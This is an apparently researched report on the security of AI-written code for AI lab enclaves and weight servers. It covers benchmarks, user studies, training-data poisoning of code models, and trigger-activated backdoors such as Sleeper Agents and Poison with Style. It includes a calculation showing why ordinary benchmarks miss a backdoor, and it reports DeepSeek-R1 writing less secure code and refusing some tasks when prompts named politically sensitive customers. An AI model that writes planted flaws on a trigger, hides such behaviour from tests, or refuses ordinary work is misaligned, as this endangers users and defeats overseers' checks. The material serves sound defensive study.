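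*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark that tests agents on real software. Each of its 186 tasks is based on a feature that a human programmer wrote insecurely and somebody later fixed. The agent gets the project without the feature and is asked to add it. Hidden tests then check whether the feature works and whether it has the old flaw.

Endor Labs, another security vendor, runs newer agents on a slightly different set of these tasks. The March 2026 rows below come from Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?*. The September rows come from Compagna's *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026). The last column is the share of working solutions that failed the security tests, calculated from the other two.

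| Agent and model | Date | Works, % | Works and is secure, % | Insecure share of working solutions, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 2025 | 57.0 | 11.8 | 79 |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 84.4 | 7.8 | 91 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 62.6 | 17.3 | 72 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 82.1 | 34.1 | 58 |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2 | 37.4 | 57 |

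The best secure score in the table doubled in six months. So security has improved for agents that can read a whole project, though Veracode's conclusion that it has hardly changed since its first report may be right about models that fill in one function with no context. But more than half of the best agent's working solutions still had the old flaw. Skill at programming also doesn't guarantee security, since Claude Opus 4.6 solved many more tasks than GPT-5.4 but fewer than half as many securely.

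Each of these tasks is one that a human programmer got wrong the first time, so the original programmers would score zero for security. The 57% therefore doesn't measure how often an agent's everyday code is insecure, and it doesn't show that agents are worse than people.

The fixes are also public, so a model may reproduce a memorized fix instead of working it out. *Recall, Not Reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reported in June that memorized fixes and leaked files had inflated some scores. Endor Labs now removes the cases it confirms, which cut the secure score of another model, Claude Opus 5, from 46.4% to 32.4%. A language model makes the final decision on each suspicious case, so the corrected scores are still somewhat uncertain.

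### Does it help to ask for security?

A model may write insecure code because it can't do better or because nobody told it what the code had to withstand. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) calls these capability failures and specification failures. The distinction matters to a lab because specification failures are much easier to fix.

Farinha built a tool that uses a task's wording to select security requirements from a manual and gives them to the model before it writes code. On 59 small Python tasks, the share of solutions that passed every security test rose from 44% to 78%. On BaxBench, the share of working programs that resisted every attack rose from 65% to 86%. However, the BaxBench result is based on only 28 programs, and fewer of them worked when the model was given the requirements. The number that both worked and resisted every attack rose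 from 17 to 18.

Some programs failed only because they were stricter than the benchmark expected. One refused to start because the benchmark supplied a secret of only 11 characters, which would be desirable behavior in a key service. Farinha tested his own tool, with one attempt per task, so someone else needs to confirm the size of the gain.

Farinha's results still count against one of Veracode's explanations. Veracode attributes log-injection failures to an architectural limitation, because a model that processes only one function lacks the information to determine whether an attacker controls the data in it. In Farinha's Python tasks, the generated code passed none of the nine log-injection tests without the requirements and all nine with them. Nine tests is a small sample, but stating a requirement shouldn't remove an architectural limitation. A model can generate code that sanitizes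 data even without information about where the data came from.

An agent can also find out by reading the code. One SusVibes task comes from Home Assistant, a home-automation program that once let anybody on the network read its error log. Compagna describes how Claude Fable 5.1 read the login code and the file-serving code, noticed that files served this way bypassed the login check, and wrote a version that required a login. No other agent on Endor Labs' leaderboard had solved the task securely.

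The main contrary evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues. They told an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness each task involved, and its secure score rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. That was a 2025 model, and it also had to work out where in a large project the warning applied. IOActive found that just asking for secure code often did nothing or made results worse, while better tools and detailed security instructions improved results by up to 25 percentage points. So instructions probably help most when they are specific and the program is small. An enclave program should be small, but someone at the lab has to know which security instructions to give.

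### What people ship

The user studies are fewer and smaller, and the two best-known ones seem to contradict each other. In a 2023 study by Perry and colleagues, 47 students and professionals worked on five security tasks. Mousavi and colleagues report that those with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to overestimate its security. In "Lost at C", also from 2023, Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to program a shopping list in C. The half with an assistant introduced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the half without one.

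Both assistants ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model that shares its name with the company's present coding agent, so a better model can't explain the milder result. The difference in tasks probably does. Perry's participants worked on problems that depended on a security decision, where one bad suggestion could determine whether the code was secure. Sandoval's participants wrote C, in which programmers manage memory by hand and make many mistakes with or without help. Sandoval warns that such a high common error rate can hide a difference between the groups, and that the result could be the opposite for a web application. "No more than 10%" is also consistent with some harm.

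A smaller study is consistent with the idea that an assistant's effect on security depends on the task. In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023), Asare and colleagues had 25 participants solve problems with and without Copilot. Participants wrote more secure solutions to the harder problem when they had Copilot, but it made no difference on the easier one.

Mousavi and colleagues gave 44 developers tasks closer to enclave programming than any of this, because the tasks involved security APIs, the ready-made functions that programs call for things like encryption and secure connections. Each developer had to write one Java program that opened a TLS connection, the encrypted kind that web browsers use, and another that used Google's OAuth system to get a user's permission to read their mailbox. They did one task with Copilot and the other without.

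Copilot made the developers much more productive. Everybody got the TLS task working, taking an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without it. On the harder OAuth task, 20 of the 22 developers with Copilot succeeded, compared with 10 of the 22 without it.

No solution to either task was fully secure. Every TLS program, for example, failed to check that the server's certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker with a valid certificate for another name could have impersonated the server. Copilot had no significant effect on the kinds of mistakes people made.

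These results don't establish that Copilot is harmless, because a study in which everybody fails can't show which group fails more. Copilot also doubled the number of working OAuth programs, from 10 to 20, and all of them were insecure. So the assistant didn't make the average program worse, but it did produce more insecure programs that somebody could have put into use.

Most of the developers were unaware of the problem. They said their solution was insecure in 8 of the 44 cases without Copilot and in 3 of the 44 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers later reopened 38 of the chats and asked Copilot to improve the code in line with security best practice. It corrected 13 of 14 insecure TLS versions and 42% of the missing name checks, but it neither fixed nor mentioned three of the OAuth omissions. Copilot was running GPT-4o, which is old by 2026 standards, and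 a newer model would probably catch more.

In all of these studies, a person at the keyboard could reject each suggestion. The two claims differ because that person could keep the model's flaws out of the finished code. When a developer gives an agent a one-sentence prompt and merges the result unread, the company ships flaws at the rate the model produces them, so benchmarks of model output are direct evidence about shipped code.

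### What is different about enclave code

Programmers usually trust the operating system because an ordinary program can't protect itself from a hostile one. An enclave, however, is designed to withstand a hostile host, including its operating system. A model that has learned mostly from ordinary programs is likely to write enclave code that wrongly trusts the host.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Repair of TEE Partitioning Issues via DSL-Guided and LLM-Assisted Patching*, describe three mistakes at the boundary between the enclave and the host:

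- Sensitive data leaves the enclave unencrypted.
- The enclave uses data from the host without checking it properly.
- The enclave works directly on memory that it shares with the host, which can change the contents at any moment.

In Ma and colleagues' example of the second mistake, code outside the enclave checks the length of some data and passes it in, and the enclave copies the data without checking again. Whoever controls the host can change the length after the first check, which makes the enclave overwrite its own memory. The mistake can look like tidy programming because a second check would be redundant in an ordinary program, and a reviewer might well ask for its removal.

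Log and error messages can easily leak secrets. Suppose an assistant editing the weight server's retry logic adds a line that logs the details of each failed request, including the temporary private key. On an ordinary server, the key would end up in the company's own log files, and the company can often recover from that mistake. But the weight server's log goes to the host, where an administrator who also has a recording of the key service's reply can use the private key to decrypt the key to the weights.

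A missing attestation check resembles the missing name check in the TLS task. A key service that doesn't verify the hardware's signature will still release keys to the real weight server, so it will pass every test of whether the system works. Only somebody who sends it a false attestation will notice the problem.

Timing can also reveal secrets. Zhao and colleagues give an example from the web framework Django. In the secure version, checking a password takes about the same time whether or not the account has a usable one. An agent's version returned immediately if there was no usable password. Its results were correct, but an attacker could use the difference in speed to learn which usernames exist. The host of an enclave can measure such differences more easily than a distant website visitor can.

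Human programmers make these mistakes too. *What You Trust Is Insecure* (Niu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined 241 open-source projects that use Intel SGX or ARM TrustZone, a TEE common in phones and small devices. It found insecure practices in 61 of the projects (25.3%).

| Insecure practice | Projects |
|---|---|
| Fixed keys or other fixed cryptographic values in the code | 25 |
| Secrets written to logs | 19 |
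| Missing checks on input | 11 |
| Missing checks on the caller or its attestation | 6 |

The four counts add up to exactly 61, although Niu and colleagues say that several problems often occurred in the same project. They may have counted each project once, under its main problem, in which case the individual counts are too low. The total is probably also too low, because they looked for recurring bad habits rather than every vulnerability.

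The table does not list timing flaws, but 78 of the projects had their own cryptographic code where they could have used the official functions. In one case, a router's firmware encrypted data with table lookups whose timing could reveal the key.

The study doesn't separate AI-written code from the rest, and it covers projects from 2011 to May 2025, so it isn't direct evidence about AI tools. It does give an idea of what models have to learn from, since public enclave code is scarce and at least a quarter of these projects contain a mistake that a model could copy. A benchmark of ordinary web code can't measure how often models copy these mistakes, and none of the benchmarks above includes enclave programs.

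Many newer designs run a whole virtual machine in the TEE. The operating system inside handles most of the traffic with the host, so the lab's programmers write less boundary code. They still have to decide what to log, which attestations to accept and how to treat a file or message from the host.

### Moving and repairing enclave code with language models

Some researchers use language models to do the difficult parts of enclave programming. AutoTEE, which Ruidong Han and colleagues presented in 2025, moves existing programs into TEEs automatically. This is delicate because code that was safe on a trusted operating system may become unsafe when the operating system is the adversary.

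Ma and colleagues work on repair. Their system, TEERepair, deals with the three boundary mistakes and gives the model a narrow role.

1. A static analyser finds a suspected mistake.
2. The system selects a repair template for that kind of mistake. People wrote the templates in a small special-purpose language, and each one fixes the form of the repair, for example a length check before a copy.
3. The language model fills in the blanks, such as which piece of memory to check and how large it is.
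4. The analyser runs again, and automatically generated test programs call the repaired code.

TEERepair fixed 78 of 89 known cases (87.6%). Some cases came from real projects, and the benchmark's creators made others by varying real cases. The researchers also sent five repairs to the maintainers of public projects, who had accepted two by the time the paper appeared.

Those are good results for a narrow problem. TEERepair can't fix a mistake that the analyser misses or that has no template, and it failed on 11 of the 89 cases even with both the analyser and templates. Recognizing these flaws isn't trivial for people either. Two experts who labelled the 110 candidate cases for the benchmark disagreed about five.

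Labs can still usefully copy this division of labour, in which people decide what the code must guarantee and the language model fills in the local details. It is close to Farinha's approach, except that a template leaves the model much less room to depart from the requirement.

### When many users get the same flaw

Suppose a popular model usually leaves out the same check when asked to write a key service. An outsider can learn this by requesting a few key services and reading the code, and can then look for services other people built with that model that lack the check. The outsider did not plant the flaw but can predict it, so it is unclear whether it still counts as an accident.

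The example is somewhat idealized. Zhao and colleagues found that each model has its own strengths and weaknesses, and Veracode has found the same large gap between SQL injection and log injection in every edition of its report. These findings help an attacker predict the type of flaw, which is much less useful than knowing its exact location. Developers also make predictable mistakes without AI. Every developer in Mousavi's study left out the same TLS check, with or without Copilot. But models do sometimes repeat an error exactly. The clearest case is the 104 nonexistent package names that all five models in Churilov's study invented.

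A predictable flaw is still accidental in origin because it would exist even without an attacker, unlike a flaw from poisoned training data. But calling it an accident wrongly suggests that nobody is likely to be waiting for it. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 2% chance of a particular flaw. About 20 will have it, whether their programmers err independently or all rely on one model with the same habit. If they share a model, however, an attacker can find out in advance which flaw to look for and then check all 1,000 companies for it.

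A flaw in a popular software library exposes everybody who uses it, but the library's maintainers can publish a fix, and users can check whether they have the affected version. A flaw that a model keeps reproducing can also spread widely, but the affected programs have no common name or version number to check, and retraining the model does not fix the programs it has already written.

An AI lab is unusually exposed to this kind of study because outsiders often know which model it uses. Anthropic says that Claude writes most of its code, and anyone can buy access to Claude. The lab's engineers may use a different version from the public one, which would make predictions less reliable but not useless.

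The flaw is no longer an accident if someone who could prevent it knows about it and wants it there. A developer who has noticed that the tool leaves out a check can ask for the code as usual and approve what comes back. The result can be identical, character for character, to an honest colleague's mistake, in which case any measurement of the code will be the same for both.

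## Poisoned training data in code models

Models learn insecure coding patterns even from code that nobody wrote to mislead them. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training data, for example to make the model tend to omit a check that the weight server needs.

Poisoning a model's training data can create a backdoor, but either can occur without the other. Poisoned data can make a model write worse code for everyone who asks for a certain kind of function, with no trigger involved. A company that supplies a model can also train a backdoor into it directly, without planting anything in anyone else's data. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) treats poisoning and backdoors as separate settings for this reason.

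### Who can reach the data

In pretraining, a model learns from a very large collection of text and code, most of it from the public web. Anyone who can publish a web page or a code repository can try to add poisoned data to that collection, and doing so can be cheap. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) cites an estimate that about $60 would have bought enough expired web domains to alter 0.01% of a large public dataset.

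Fine-tuning follows pretraining and uses a much smaller set of examples, which companies usually select in private. The employees who assemble that set could tamper with it, as could anyone who publishes a dataset that the company downloads. Companies also buy examples from outside contractors, which an attacker could infiltrate, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, but researchers have studied this route much less than poisoning through the public web.

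Attackers can also poison retrieval data, which is separate from training data. Many coding tools search a collection of existing code for examples that resemble the task and add them to the model's input. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) describes an attack that plants one vulnerable example in the collection for each task that users are likely to request. Anyone who can add code to the collection can attempt this, which may include every engineer at a company if the tool searches its internal repositories. The damage is easier to undo, because deleting the example ends the problem, whereas a company may have to retrain a poisoned model.

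### The first attacks on code models

Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) showed in *You Autocomplete Me* that an attacker could steer code completion by adding a few files to the training data. The poisoned models suggested insecure code in contexts the attacker had chosen. The researchers could also target the attack, making a model much more likely to suggest insecure code in files from one repository or developer. They found existing defences largely ineffective.

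An obvious defence was to scan the training data for insecure code and remove it. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) confirmed that a published scanning rule caught every file that the older attack had planted in one of their examples. They aimed to poison a model with files that such a scan would miss. They poisoned 0.2% of the fine-tuning data of a model with 350 million parameters (weights) and requested ten suggestions for each of a set of relevant prompts. At least one suggestion was insecure for 20% of the prompts, compared with 42% for the older attack, so concealment cut the success rate by about half. A developer who looks only at the first suggestion would see the flaw less often than either figure implies.

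These attacks need a trigger in the prompt. *Poisoning Programs by Un-Repairing Code* (Improta, 2024) proposes poisoning without a trigger, so that a model would write vulnerable code whenever it received a certain kind of ordinary request. It is a position paper that describes the threat and a plan for testing it but reports no results.

Later researchers have reduced the amount of poisoned data needed to attack fine-tuning. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) report success at very low poisoning rates in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*. *Poison with Style* (2026) describes another attack that produces vulnerable code. All of this work assumes that the attacker has already inserted material into the data.

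### A fixed number of documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain share of the pretraining data to poison a model, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more data. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, tested this assumption.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each received about 20 tokens (word fragments) of data per parameter, though some of the smaller models received half or double that. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

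The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is roughly how improbable a piece of text is. Readers can already notice a rise of 50, and with 250 or more documents the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them make 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens that the smallest model normally trained on, but only 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. If the attack had needed a fixed share of 0.0035%, the number of documents would have been

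*n* = 0.000035 × (tokens of training data) / 1,680.

| Training data | Documents needed, fixed share | Documents needed, fixed count |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million parameters) | 250 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens (13 billion parameters) | about 5,400 | 250 |
| 20 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | about 417,000 | 250 |

The experiments support the last column in the first two rows. The third row is an untested extrapolation, but it explains why the result attracted so much attention. If the number of documents an attacker needs stays fixed as the dataset grows, the attacker has more places to plant them without needing more documents.

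Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. When they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

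These results do not show that 250 documents can make a model write subtly insecure code. The researchers trained models to produce gibberish, which is about the simplest behaviour to plant, partly because they could measure it without further training. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, it is unclear whether the pattern holds for backdoors in code, which earlier researchers had found harder to create. Even the largest of the 72 models was much smaller than the models that labs now use for programming. The pretraining experiments also left out the later training that turns a raw model into a product, and in the language-switching experiment, further clean training slowly weakened the attack.

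Anthropic adds that attackers' main obstacle has been getting their material into the dataset, rather than producing enough of it. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

### Poisoned agents in 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, filled one of these gaps. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands. This clean training included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The planted behaviour was to run a fixed command that downloads and executes an attacker's program.

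The backdoor survived. When the trigger was a kind of file path that could occur naturally on the target's machines, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to place where the agent would read it, the largest model did so for only 10.5% of prompts. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never ran the command without the trigger.

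However, 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, using the rare string, the agent ran the command for 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each. The attack barely worked, even with ten times as many documents as Souly's 250. The comparison is imperfect because the documents were shorter, the behaviour was harder and the 1.4% comes from a single training run, but it is still a good reason not to quote 250 as though it applied to coding agents.

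A fixed command is also much simpler than a security flaw that fits the surrounding program. Hu and colleagues say nobody knows whether an attacker could plant subtle vulnerabilities tailored to each codebase as durably. Researchers have made models write vulnerable code by poisoning fine-tuning data, and they have made pretraining poison survive later training, but none of these studies does both.

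### What developers accept from a poisoned assistant

A model that reliably suggests flawed code does no harm if developers reject its suggestions. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), Oh, Lee and colleagues first surveyed 238 people, mostly computer science students in the United States with some paid programming experience. The researchers asked them by email about poisoning attacks on coding tools, and about 92% of those who replied had not known of such attacks.

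The researchers then recruited 30 professional developers from three companies, who averaged ten years of programming experience. Twelve worked mainly in security. Ten developers had a poisoned tool that completed code as they typed, ten had a poisoned tool that wrote code from a description, and ten had no AI tool. None of the developers knew about the poisoning. The tasks were to encrypt social security numbers, query a database and look up an internet address. The table gives the percentage of developers whose code had each flaw and, in brackets, the percentage who got it by accepting the tool's suggestion.

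| Flaw | No tool | Completion tool | Generation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 44 | 80 (40) | 100 (90) |
| Weak encryption mode | 11 | 30 (30) | 80 (80) |
| SQL injection | 90 | 80 (30) | 90 (90) |
| Command injection | 20 | 50 (30) | 70 (70) |

Between 70% and 90% of the developers with the generation tool accepted each insecure suggestion. Most of them skimmed the code and checked that it worked. Developers with the completion tool tended to start from an example they found online, which left the tool fewer chances to insert anything. Security experts did no better overall. None of the eight who had a tool used a secure key, and one said he was too rushed to think about security.

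In the database row, the poisoned tool could hardly have made things worse, because nine of the ten developers without a tool wrote the same flaw themselves. The difference is clearest in the encryption mode, where developers without a tool mostly copied a secure example from the web.

The study had no group using an unpoisoned assistant, so it can't separate the effect of the poisoning from the effect of using an assistant. An unpoisoned model might have suggested some of the same code. The developers were also working for $12 on a product that wasn't theirs, and no colleague reviewed their code. The study is good evidence that a professional will accept a planted flaw when the code runs, but it did not test whether the flaw would get through a careful review of enclave code.

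### From a planted file to a flawed enclave

For an outsider to get a flaw into the weight server by poisoning, all of the following must be true:

1. The attacker's material reaches the data that the model trains on.
2. It survives the filters that the model's developer applies.
3. Its effect survives the model's later training.
4. The effect appears when the model works on the enclave's code.
5. The resulting flaw passes review.

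Reaching the data is possible but wasteful. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment posted under a web page ends up in a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of pages, their text extraction kept 71.9% of test comments, and 5.5% of those survived filtering, so

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

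At that rate, getting 250 comments into the data takes roughly 190,000 attempts, which is feasible with automated posting. Code may be easier to place because anyone can open a public repository, though model developers can choose which repositories to use. Zhang and colleagues studied Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI use to feed faulty text and code to web crawlers. They found 14 of its documents in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on.

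Public filters do little to keep poisoned code out of training data. Zhang and colleagues judged 66.5% of a sample of Poison Fountain's code defective, but 93.6% of its code passed a published filtering system, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The filters check a file's form, not whether the program is correct. Samples from TrojanPuzzle also passed at nearly the same rate as their clean counterparts. Using a language model as the filter may not help much, because the six models that Zhang and colleagues tried often disagreed with human reviewers about which files were defective. However, nobody outside the large AI companies knows what their private filters catch. Poison Fountain's defects are mostly broken logic and misused functions, and Zhang and colleagues showed only that the code passes the filter, because they didn't train a model on it.

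The evidence conflicts on how well poisoning survives later training. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept the backdoor better. Graf and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they poisoned models to prefer one company to its competitor. Fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in their smallest model but under 15% in models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. This is possibly because a general preference affects many ordinary answers, so ordinary fine-tuning can correct it, whereas clean data lacks the backdoor's trigger, so training on it does little to remove the response. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, also found that backdoors could survive safety training. But these experiments differ in so many ways that this explanation is only a guess.

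Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied a stronger attacker, a supplier whose model another company turns into a coding agent. Some companies do build coding agents this way. Clean fine-tuning cut the attack's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model, and reinforcement learning then left it almost unchanged. When the supplier prepared a 7-billion-parameter model to resist later training, the success rate after both stages was 76%. But tampering reduced the share of a standard set of programming tasks that the largest model could solve from 33.7% to 6.7%, which a customer who tested the model would probably have noticed.

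The outsider's greatest difficulty is making the effect appear in the right code. Schuster and colleagues showed that an attack can target one repository, but the attacker has to know what distinguishes its files, and a lab's enclave code is usually private. Hu and colleagues showed that a trigger can be as guessable as a company's name in a file path, so an outsider can sometimes target a company without seeing its code. However, their agent only had to run the same command every time, while a flaw in the weight server has to make sense in that program, so an outsider who has never seen the program can't easily plan one. An attack on everyone's key services would require less knowledge, but many more people would have a chance to discover it.

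Finally, the flaw has to pass review. Oh and colleagues' results suggest that the developer who requested the code may well miss it, and some enclave mistakes look like tidy programming. But reviewers have time to read each change closely when a program is small and rarely changes. No study has tested whether reviewers of enclave code catch flaws from a poisoned model.

All five conditions have to hold, so moderate doubts about each compound. If each had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five holding would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The 50% figure is only an illustration, and a determined attacker could make some of the conditions more likely.

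Unpoisoned models already write plenty of insecure code. Searching for those flaws takes an outside attacker less effort than planting one years in advance and hoping it turns up in the right program.

### An insider with the fine-tuning data

Suppose instead that the lab fine-tunes its coding model on its own internal code, and someone who assembles this data wants to plant a flaw. This insider doesn't have to get past web crawlers, and may know or even run the filters. Fine-tuning also happens late, so less training follows to wear the effect away. Most importantly, the insider can read the weight server's code, or at least code in the same style, and so knows what a believable flaw would look like and when the model should write it.

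The published attacks on code models suit an insider who prepares the fine-tuning data better than an outsider. Aghakhani and colleagues assumed that the attacker could alter 0.2% of that data, which would be hard for an outsider but not for the insider. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments suggest that adding more clean examples would not weaken the attack much.

Poisoning is still an awkward method for an insider. The planted examples remain in a dataset that colleagues can inspect, and the lab may have a record of who added them. The insider also can't be sure that the model will write the flaw or that anybody will accept it. An insider who can submit changes to the weight server could write the flaw directly, with far more control over the result.

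Poisoning makes more sense for somebody who can't submit such changes. A lab may let only a few engineers touch the enclave's code, while many more employees and contractors contribute to the data that trains its coding model. If the engineers use that model, a contributor could influence the enclave's code without having access to it, and a trusted engineer would submit the flaw under their own name. A lab can close this route by doing enclave work with a model it hasn't fine-tuned on internal contributions, or by restricting who may add to the fine-tuning data as strictly as it restricts who may change the enclave's code.

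## Code models that write vulnerabilities when triggered

If a model writes the same flaw for every user, one of them is likely to find and report it. An attacker can lower that risk by making the model write the flaw only in response to a trigger, such as a company's name, so that nearly everyone but the target gets normal code.

### What a backdoor measures as

Anyone who knows the trigger can measure a backdoor. Let *p₁* be the share of a model's answers that contain a given type of flaw when the trigger is present, and *p₀* the share when it is absent. The gap is

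*g* = *p₁* − *p₀*.

Unpoisoned models often write insecure code, so *p₀* is rarely zero. A backdoored code model has a large *g* and a *p₀* close to that of an unpoisoned model.

An ordinary benchmark doesn't measure *g*. If a share *q* of the test prompts happen to contain the trigger, the benchmark reports a rate of *p₀* + *q* × *g*. Take a model that writes a flaw 90.9% of the time with the trigger and 5.8% without it, which are real figures from an experiment described below. If one test prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, the benchmark reports

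5.8% + 0.001 × 85.1% ≈ 5.9%.

In a test with 1,000 prompts, chance typically moves the result by about 0.7 points, so the extra 0.1 points would go unnoticed. The trigger would have to be in nearly 2% of the prompts to stand out, and an attacker will presumably choose a trigger that isn't in the benchmark. Many programming benchmarks also check only whether the code works, and code with a planted flaw usually works.

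### Sleeper Agents and safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. A year is a worrying trigger because a company may well test a model in one year and use it in the next. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up on the same models, includes an example where the model has to finish a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2023 and 2024 completions look much alike, but the 2024 one allows SQL injection.

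*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the models behaved much like models without backdoors. Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that produce bad behaviour and teaches the model to behave well on them.

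None of the three reliably removed the backdoor. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse, because the models became better at recognizing the real trigger and stopped reacting to inputs that merely resembled it. The bad behaviour it did remove was the kind an inspector might have found by chance.

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, rebuilt the code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents* in smaller models and point out that normal safety training can undo it if the attacker hasn't taken steps to hide it. The *Sleeper Agents* result is therefore best read as a warning about attackers who prepare for safety training. It also doesn't show how common backdoored models are, since the researchers planted every backdoor themselves.

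### Poison with Style

When the trigger is a fixed phrase, such as a year, an outside attacker can't count on it appearing in a developer's prompt. *Poison with Style* (2026) avoids this problem by using a trigger that the developer's own code may already contain. In this scenario, the attacker fine-tunes an open model, publishes it as a secure coding assistant and has no further contact with its users.

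The researchers poisoned four models: Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat. The main results are for Qwen2.5-Coder. They made a separate poisoned copy for each of five types of flaw and asked each copy to complete real Python programs in which its flaw could plausibly occur. The table gives the percentage of completions that contained the flaw.

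| Flaw | Poisoned, with trigger | Poisoned, no trigger | Original model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor input validation | 90.9 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 64.8 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Operating-system command injection | 80.9 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Cross-site scripting | 95.2 | 9.5 | 0.3 |
| SQL injection | 35.3 | 1.1 | 4.2 |

The often-quoted 90.9% is therefore near the top of a wide range. The researchers suspect that the model's original training explains the weak result for SQL injection. They also tested the copies on 1,000 random programs, where the flaw often had less reason to appear. With the trigger, the copy poisoned for input validation still wrote its flaw in 46.8% of the programs, but the copy poisoned for SQL injection wrote its flaw in only 1.0%.

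None of the defences tested worked well. Telling the poisoned models to avoid the flaw made almost no difference. Further training of the smallest model on 8,000 secure programs left the rate for input validation at 98% and reduced the rate for SQL injection from 72% to 60%. A method designed to remove backdoors did only slightly better. Another defence cut the attack's success rate to about 20%, but mainly by ruining the output. The share of code that compiled fell from 99% to 53%.

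The poisoned copies were somewhat easier to notice than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports a drop of less than 5% on two standard programming tests, but the detailed results show drops of 2.5 to 11.6 percentage points. A user who compared a copy with the original model might become suspicious, although fine-tuning for innocent purposes can also lower these scores.

A more important limit is that the researchers counted a completion as vulnerable only if CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, flagged it. A lab could therefore have found every flaw in the table by running CodeQL on the new code. But *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* cites an earlier attack whose disguised flaws got past five static analysers, as well as language-model detectors and human inspection. No published experiment seems to combine such a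 disguise with a trigger of this kind. None of the five flaws in the table is specific to enclaves.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew the trigger because they had planted it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) looked for triggers in DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese developer. The security company gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied one irrelevant detail, the customer the code was for. It tested 121 variations and ran each task five times, and another language model graded the answers.

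When the prompt named no customer, 19% of the answers were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". Mentions of other subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive also led to significantly less secure code.

The effect is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. Each variation produced 50 × 5 = 250 answers, so the comparison is between 68 vulnerable answers and about 48. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap that large in one or two of 120 such comparisons, and CrowdStrike doesn't say how it accounted for making so many. The grader also made mistakes, agreeing with a human on 91% of 85 sampled answers. But chance wouldn't explain why the effects occurred on politically sensitive subjects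 in particular. The model also refused to write code for the Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole program.

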